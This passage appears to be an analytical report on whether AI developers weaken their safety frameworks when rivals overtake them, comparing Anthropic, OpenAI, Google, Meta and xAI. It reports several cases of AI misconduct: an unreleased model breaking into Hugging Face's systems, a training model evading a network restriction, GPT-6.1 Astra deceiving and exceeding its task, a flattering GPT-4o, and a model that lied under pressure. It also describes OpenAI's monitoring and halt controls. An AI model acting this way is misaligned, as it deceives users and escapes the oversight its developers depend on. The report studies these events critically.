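Anthropic has some procedures that make this reasoning harder to abuse. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the report unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, in which case both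 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main defence of its current policy is that a company acting alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The same reasoning lay behind its decision to stop promising that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low.

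The argument is plausible if the company that pauses is more careful than those that would replace it, and if its pause would not influence them. Every company has a reason to believe that it is the more careful one. The racing models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cast some doubt on the assumption that a pause would not influence rivals, but neither covers the case where a careful company gives way to a reckless one.

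A conditional promise can also give rivals a reason to be careful, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of mutual restraint. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors could work similarly, because a rival that can demonstrate its own precautions gets some assurance that Anthropic won't exploit them. An unconditional promise would offer more assurance, but only if rivals believed Anthropic would keep it.

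Williams and Freund defended the change partly on grounds of honesty. Anthropic could have kept its old promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have used the footnote to avoid pausing, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They also thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused, so they considered the practical loss modest. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

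### Who judges the rivals?

All these clauses depend on companies judging their competitors, and a company that wants to hurry has an incentive to judge them harshly. The evidence is also poor, because a company can test a rival's released model but can't easily inspect the rival's security against theft or its safeguards on models in internal use. For its routine comparisons, OpenAI plans to rely on "any public evidence" of what safeguards other developers have applied.

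Loose standards make the comparison harder still. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, says that OpenAI's requirements for models with High capability are very vague and don't make clear what level of assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell how strong OpenAI's own safeguards must be, they will struggle to check whether a rival's are comparable or whether OpenAI's remain better. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis that welcomes the latest revision overall, finds that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

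Poor information especially weakens the argument that conditional promises encourage restraint. Companies may learn of a rival's conduct late, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh studied, and they may also misread what they see. If Alder mistakenly concludes that Birch has weak safeguards and lowers its own, Birch can truthfully cite Alder's lower standard when reviewing its own policy. Independent inspectors could prevent this by checking both companies, but none of the clauses requires a company to get an outside opinion of a rival before it acts.

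### Has any company invoked a clause?

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy comes closest, since it relied on the same reasoning about careless rivals. But Anthropic openly changed the policy rather than using the footnote in the old one to make an exception.

OpenAI had an obvious occasion to consider its clause in August 2026, when it found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still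 on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring of models, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and announced stronger safeguards for the release.

OpenAI did not cite rivals' conduct as a reason to do less. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mentioned developments outside the company as a reason to prepare for them urgently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, but it is a weak test of the clause, because OpenAI was at or near the front on capability at the time and no rival was clearly ahead with a comparably dangerous, poorly protected model.

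Although no company has publicly invoked such a provision, one may have relied on a competitor's behaviour in an ordinary release decision. Google can take rivals' weak safeguards into account without announcing it, and OpenAI can do much the same under section 4.2.

OpenAI's clause may soon change. The company told reporters in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Those practices include structured evidence of safety before a major training run continues. If OpenAI makes such evidence a firm requirement, it will have to decide whether a careless rival could still justify an exception.

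## Do AI companies that are behind promise less or withdraw more?

AI companies that are behind tend to promise less than the leaders, but there is little evidence that they withdraw more. One study tracked individual commitments across successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. It found the highest rates of weakening at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the most capable.

### Who promises the most?

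Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A definite promise to act scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" acting.

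Anthropic scored highest (34 percent), followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54 percent, so even the top two scorers lack many promises that a competitor has already made.

Stelling and colleagues counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the leaders in capability. Their frameworks scored 25 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for the other seven companies. Among the five, though, capability doesn't predict scores well. Google had the top model for a few weeks in late 2025, yet its framework scored lower than that of G42, an Emirati company that has never been close to leading. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework. The scores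 also measure only what companies wrote, so a careful company whose framework lacked detail would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4 points, and no company averaged more than 2.66, a C+.

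The table compares these grades with a rough ranking of the companies' models from about the same time, based on *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Company | Safety score, July 2026 | SemiAnalysis' view of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | One of two leaders |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | One of two leaders |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Briefly prominent in late 2025, since faded |
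| Meta | 1.32 | Back in the race since April 2026 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.88, 0.87, 0.47 | Too short of computing power to reach the front |

More capable companies also scored higher on safety. xAI and Mistral, which also trailed, scored 0.65 and 0.33. But among the top four companies, the match could easily be luck. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of those would fit because the two leaders are tied, so a match would happen by chance 1 time in 12. Adding the three Chinese companies makes a coincidence much less likely, but they work under different laws and publish less about safety. With so few companies, nobody can tell whether a company's lead, money, nationality or founders' original aims explain the scores.

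The order of the top three also stayed the same when the leader changed. Anthropic came first in the previous edition too, in winter 2025, when Google and then OpenAI had the best model on the Epoch index. If a company's safety grade depended mainly on its current position, the order should have changed.

The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers share its concerns. Companies gain points on two of the indicators for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

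The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, so they had far less to withdraw.

### Which companies weakened their promises?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines what companies removed from their earlier policies, which a grade for the current policy doesn't show. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions.

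For each commitment, Zhu checked whether the company had changed what it covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. Zhu then classed the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new. For example, Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that accelerates AI research "substantially", such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. In version 3.0, the company removed the mention of doubling and referred only to "historical rates". Zhu counted this as a weakening because the new wording is harder to test.

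Zhu also compared each change with the company's explanation of the revision. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone who read only that explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the company named the subject but not the direction, and silent if it did neither. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so Zhu classed the change to the research threshold as partly announced.

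Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure makes the revisions look worse than they were, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48 percent. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the original share falls from 75 to 70 percent.

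The counts for each company below combine all the revisions that Zhu traced.

| Company | Revisions traced | Changed commitments that were weakened, removed or moved | New commitments | Changes silent or only partly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 10 | 57% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 of 117 (88%) | 48 | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 | 86% |
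| xAI | 4 | 43 of 66 (65%) | 22 | No explanation published |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 of 39 (59%) | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 57 | 67% |

If trailing companies withdrew more, we would expect close to the opposite of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had unusually demanding policies, so they had more to weaken, but the pattern remains when the comparison includes commitments that did not change. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite weakened, removed or moved 56 of the 69 commitments in the previous version, and OpenAI's April 2025 revision did the same to 30 of 41. The largest revisions at xAI and Meta affected 24 of 48 and 11 of 49 commitments in these ways.

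Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI on the Epoch index when it made both of the revisions traced here. It mostly weakened its commitments in September 2025, but in April 2026 it strengthened ten and weakened six.

Among the companies that explained their revisions, 64 percent of changes were silent or only partly announced, including 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. Completely silent changes made up 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings, so the difference arises mainly because companies often mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment without making clear that they had loosened it.

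Zhu's counts give a minor reporting rule the same weight as a promise to pause. Zhu did not trace most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, for which the company published marked-up copies showing every edit. No second person coded the changes independently, and the reliability checks used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The models' coding matched Zhu's closely on the direction of changes but much less on whether companies had announced them, so the figures on weakening are more reliable than those on unannounced changes.

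### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI have both spent long periods behind the leaders, and in 2026 their safety policies moved in different directions.

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones available. Zhu found that by 28 March Meta had replaced the file under the same version number and deleted the words "match or". The policy no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. This change fits the hypothesis, because a company trying to catch up benefits most from such an exemption.

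A year later Meta was trying to return to the front. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first model since it hired Alexandr Wang to lead its AI work (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). SemiAnalysis suggested that Muse Spark arguably compared less well with rival models than Llama 3 had. Meta released a new policy with the model, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control to the risks that Meta tests for. Meta also promised a report on the risks of each new frontier model and a public description of how the model should behave. The old test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The new one is whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, so Meta can no longer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

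However, Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models. The old instruction was "Do not release", and the new one is "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, since the old policy also called for reducing such a model's risk to a moderate level. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous", which is fair for most of its contents but not for this rule.

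xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version appeared in August. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with a statement that it "may" do so. But the revision wasn't all in one direction. Zhu counted 17 weakened or removed commitments, 10 strengthened ones and 7 new ones.

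One numerical limit in xAI's August policy barred it from deploying a model that lied half the time or more on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 72 percent of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If the written policy contained no such exception, the release was a breach. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it would judge whether risks were acceptable. It published no explanation for any of its revisions.

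Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's grade improved only from D to D+, and it gained places partly because xAI's and Z.ai's grades fell. xAI's fall can't be a response to its June revision, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Some of the fall may reflect the new edition's added indicator on serious incidents and the fact that, for the first time, xAI didn't return the survey. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

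### What else could explain a weakened promise?

If losing a lead causes a company to weaken its promises, the change should come after a rival passes it, and the rival should not make a similar change at the same time. The pressure on the company should also ease if it regains the lead. Other explanations predict different timing.

A promise can become harder to keep because the company's own models improve. If this is why companies weaken their promises, they would do so as their models approached a danger threshold, whatever their rivals were doing, and the leaders would usually do so first. The high rates of weakening at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this explanation better than the loss of a lead. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities.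 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason more to do with competition, saying that the company couldn't bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". A good test would be whether a company with a comfortable lead weakens its promise as it approaches a threshold, because losing the lead couldn't be the reason.

A change in the political climate should affect companies in the same country at roughly the same time, whether they are leading or behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American, and all three loosened their promises between April 2025 and April 2026. That is consistent with a political change, but also with companies copying each other. US politics is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Naver, a South Korean company, also weakened most of the commitments it changed in July 2026. California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, does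 not seem to have reversed the trend. Before then, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent afterwards.

If investor pressure drives changes to safety commitments, those changes should come around funding rounds, stock market listings or disappointing results, even at a company with the best model. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. However, Meta loosened its release rule even though Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the company's votes and other shareholders cannot force a change. Commitments can therefore weaken without investor pressure, though it may still matter at companies that depend on raising money.

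Sometimes a company changes a commitment because it has learned that a precaution is unnecessary or that a test doesn't work. In that case, the evidence should predate the change, and the company should keep the new rule even if it regains the lead. It should also strengthen some commitments, since it should learn that some were too weak. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision seems to fit this pattern better than OpenAI's, which weakened 30 commitments and strengthened only two. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may also change its public wording without changing what it does internally.

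Finally, the original promise may have been badly drafted. If so, its problems should appear early, whether the company is ahead or behind, and the company should replace it with one that serves the same purpose. xAI's honesty limit caused trouble within a week, which fits this explanation. But xAI removed the number altogether, which looks less like a repair. If the limit really was unsuitable for coding models, xAI could have set a different one for them.

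More than one of these explanations can apply to the same revision, because a company that loses its lead may also face impatient investors. Researchers could test whether revisions follow a loss of rank by recording each company's capability rank in the months before every revision in Zhu's collection. But the collection has only nineteen pairs of successive versions, and the top ranks have changed every few months. The most useful evidence would be the date each company began drafting its changes, which would show whether a rival's success came before the decision or only before the announcement.

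## What did Google and OpenAI do when they were overtaken?

Google and OpenAI have both lost a lead. Leaked documents and dated announcements show roughly when each changed its safety practices. Google loosened its standards for releasing AI products within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. OpenAI neglected or weakened several promises while it was still ahead on capability, then tightened its rules in 2026, when Anthropic had higher revenue.

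### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the company did not open either to the public. Two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned them down, at least once because the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

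Google was cautious more out of habit than because it had promised to be. Its AI Principles, published by chief executive Sundar Pichai in 2018, committed the company to building and testing AI for safety, but not to withholding chatbots. Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. A chatbot that answers questions directly might also leave less room for search advertising. Google lost little by waiting as long as no rival offered such a chatbot.

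Google did not welcome criticism even when it was ahead. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

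### The code red and Bard

About three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google's management declared a "code red". Pichai reassigned teams to build AI products in time for a conference expected the following May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) pointed out that Google's executives were still cautious in public about new AI features.

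In January 2023 the New York Times obtained a slide presentation of Google's plans. According to Deccan Herald's version of the story, Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. It would also "recalibrate" how much risk it would take when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner, and development teams would find ways to do some reviews themselves. Google set a higher standard for the search chatbot than for other products. For those, it aimed to curb problems such as toxic content and misinformation rather than prevent them.

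This is the most direct evidence from any AI company that losing a lead weakens safety standards. Google explicitly proposed accepting more risk within weeks of a rival's success. Lack of money can't explain the proposal, because Google was one of the most profitable companies in the world. Its search business was also still dominant, so the company was reacting mainly to what it might lose.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. That month, thousands of employees saw internal messages warning about the launch, according to Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. Bloomberg reported that one tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another said its scuba diving advice could get people killed.

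Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in March. Press reports said that Jen Gennai, who ran Google's responsible innovation group, had overruled reviewers who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard should launch, because it was an experiment, and that she had added risks to their assessment. On either account, Google released Bard even though some of its own reviewers thought it wasn't ready. Outsiders can't establish whether Google broke its own rules, because they don't know how much authority those reviewers had.

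### New promises, a dropped ban and a late report

Google also made new safety promises while it was behind. In July 2023 it joined other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on significant new models. That October, Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described how the company evaluated its models, tried to make them misbehave and shared information about risks. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024. Governments had asked companies for such promises, so the promises are not evidence that falling behind made Google more careful. But they do show that a company can accept more risk in its launches while adding to its written commitments.

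On 4 February 2025, Google removed a section of its AI Principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis published an explanation of the new principles that cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They didn't draw attention to the deletion. The same day, Google issued a second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added recommendations on security and on models that might deceive their operators.

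Manyika and Hassabis described a competition between countries, so Google's position among AI companies may have had little to do with the change. OpenAI had deleted its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while GPT-4 was still the top model on the Epoch index, so a company can drop such a promise without having fallen behind.

Google's next lapse came as it was catching up. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, its standard summary of a model's testing, until 16 April. Critics found the six-page document short on safety details. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it had kept them, and had earlier described the March version as experimental. But anyone could use that version, and exempting experimental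 releases would let a company delay its reporting by labelling a public release experimental.

Gemini 2.5 Pro debuted in first place on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. Google was late with the safety documentation for a model that put it ahead on one measure, so it is hard to attribute the delay only to being behind.

### Did Google's commitments recover with Gemini?

When Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Epoch index in November 2025, Google published a model card at launch and, later that month, a separate report assessing the model against Google's safety framework. This was a clear improvement on its reporting in the spring. But by then Google had faced months of criticism, and California had passed a law that would require such reports from January, so regaining the lead may not be the reason for the improvement.

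Google did not restore its ban on weapons work. In December 2025 the US defence department made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI. Google revised its safety framework in April 2026, after OpenAI had retaken first place, and Zhu found that the revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. If commercial pressure alone had held Google's standards down, they should have risen when the pressure eased and fallen when it returned.

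### OpenAI's record by date

OpenAI's record is longer and more mixed. The table gives its position on whichever measures are clearest for each date.

| Date | OpenAI's position | What OpenAI did | Effect on its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Behind Google in research | Promised to assist a safer project that was close to success | New promise |
| July 2023 | First on capability and users | Pledged 20 percent of its computing power to alignment | New promise |
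| July 2023 to May 2024 | First on capability for most of the period, with a shrinking lead | Reportedly refused its alignment team much of that computing power, then disbanded the team | Arguably breached |
| December 2023 | First on capability | Published its first Preparedness Framework | Strengthened |
| January 2024 | First on capability | Deleted its ban on military uses | Weakened without notice |
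| May 2024 | Close to Anthropic and Google on capability | Reportedly tested GPT-4o for about a week | Weaker practice |
| April 2025 | Close to Google on capability, first on users | Shortened tests and revised its framework | Weakened openly |
| November 2025 | Behind Google on capability, first on users | Left "safely" out of its mission in a tax filing | Disputed meaning |
| December 2025 | Briefly behind Google on capability | Declared a code red | No known change |
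| August 2026 | Behind Anthropic on revenue, near the front on capability | Slowed Astra and paused some training | Kept and strengthened |
| September 2026 | Behind on revenue, first or tied on capability | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept |
| October 2026 | Behind on revenue, tied on capability | Confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers | Disputed |
| November 2026 | Behind Anthropic on revenue and the Artificial Analysis index | Described stricter rules for training and release | Strengthened |

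### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when Google was the leading company in AI research. OpenAI was worried that the late stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

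Most safety promises become harder to keep when a company falls behind, but OpenAI's promise to stop competing applies only once a rival is ahead. If OpenAI kept it, falling behind would lead the company to drop out of the race, which is the opposite of what racing models predict.

One weakness of the promise is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed, with the details left to "case-by-case agreements". Another is that a small lead on a capability index wouldn't meet the condition. If Anthropic had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 58 percent chance, Anthropic would pass the probability test, but OpenAI could reasonably deny that Anthropic was going to get there first.

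OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise, even though several rivals have led on capability since 2024. Its condition may never have been met. But OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of whether Anthropic or Google meets it, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise still affects its decisions.

### What became of the 20 percent

When OpenAI pledged computing power in July 2023, it also created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, about six months after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had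 repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the 20 percent it had pledged.

In August 2024, Altman restated the pledge as a commitment of at least 20 percent of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This was much broader than the original purpose of controlling superhuman AI. It could include ordinary work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway, such as stopping ChatGPT from producing abusive text.

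On a strict reading, OpenAI still had time to keep its pledge, which ran for four years. The pledge covered only the computing power that the company had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is only a fortieth of its 2026 total. The pledge therefore became easier to keep over time, and it was hardest to keep in the first year, when chips were scarce and the team reportedly went short.

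OpenAI had the top model for most of that first year, so losing the lead can't explain the shortfall. Its shrinking lead may have contributed, since Google and Anthropic were closing in by the winter, and so may have demand for ChatGPT, which required the same chips. Fortune's reporting doesn't show how much either mattered, but the case shows that a leader can neglect an expensive promise within months of making it.

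### Shorter tests as rivals closed in

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Washington Post reported that staff had to fit the main safety tests into about a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

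OpenAI's defence was that it had become more efficient. When it revised its Preparedness Framework that month, it said that models now improved more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep pace. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". Automation can shorten some of the work, and many of the new models were smaller steps than GPT-4 had been. But it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which two months of exploration might reveal.

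The revised framework was criticised for more than its competitor clause. OpenAI had previously required tests of whether a model could be dangerously persuasive. Fortune reported critics' objections that the company had made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and other policies.

These changes fit the theory that a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. They fit less well with the idea that OpenAI was responding to losing the lead. Anthropic took first place on the Epoch index for a time in 2024, but OpenAI was back in front well before it revised the framework.

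### OpenAI's own code red

About two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro came out, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, but not safety tests. As far as is publicly known, the code red did not include a decision to accept more risk, whereas Google's had in 2022.

According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers people liked. This part of the plan was relevant to safety because OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users excessively, and it later concluded that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

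OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December with safety documentation. The day before, it had warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk and announced the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of outside security experts, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI regained first place on capability that month, so there was very little time to observe how it behaved while behind.

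A more serious accusation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity without applying the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it had no firm evidence this model could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

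### The missing word in the mission statement

US non-profits describe their mission in an annual tax return called Form 990. In its return for 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, filed in November 2025, the mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, pointed out in The Conversation that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely".

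The change looks less serious beside OpenAI's Charter, which had used almost exactly the new wording since 2018. OpenAI may only have brought the tax return into line with its usual mission statement. The Charter also discusses safety at length, whereas the tax return now gives only the mission.

The filing probably wasn't a response to Gemini 3 Pro, although both came out in the same month. OpenAI had completed its corporate restructuring a few weeks earlier, which is a more likely reason for lawyers to revise the mission statement and would also explain why the phrase about financial return disappeared. The mission statement is also too broad to require any particular test or safeguard.

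### The tightening of 2026

OpenAI began restricting its own models more heavily in July 2026. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI disclosed Astra's possible Critical rating and promised to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. This if-then commitment worked roughly as intended, since OpenAI acted on a preliminary result.

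The company's August statement also acknowledged gaps in its earlier monitoring. OpenAI had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It extended monitoring to all training and testing with tool use for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

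On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to halt the task, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI stopped work again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

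During that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was more persistent than its predecessor, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain also described a high level of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back.

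OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement at working without human help, but it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It therefore still had new products to sell after the cancellation. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next version on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. By then, though, Anthropic had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

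Besides safety, OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to withhold the model. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially for the business customers OpenAI was trying to win from Anthropic. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when evidence of restraint would have been useful. Still, OpenAI withheld a more capable model when it badly needed sales, which counts against any simple rule that a company behind on revenue will lower its standards.

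In November, OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's development into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reported that a central control can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release. The procedures are demanding, but much of the document describes current practice, which binds OpenAI less than a promise about what it will do if a rival pulls ahead.

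### Three dismissed researchers

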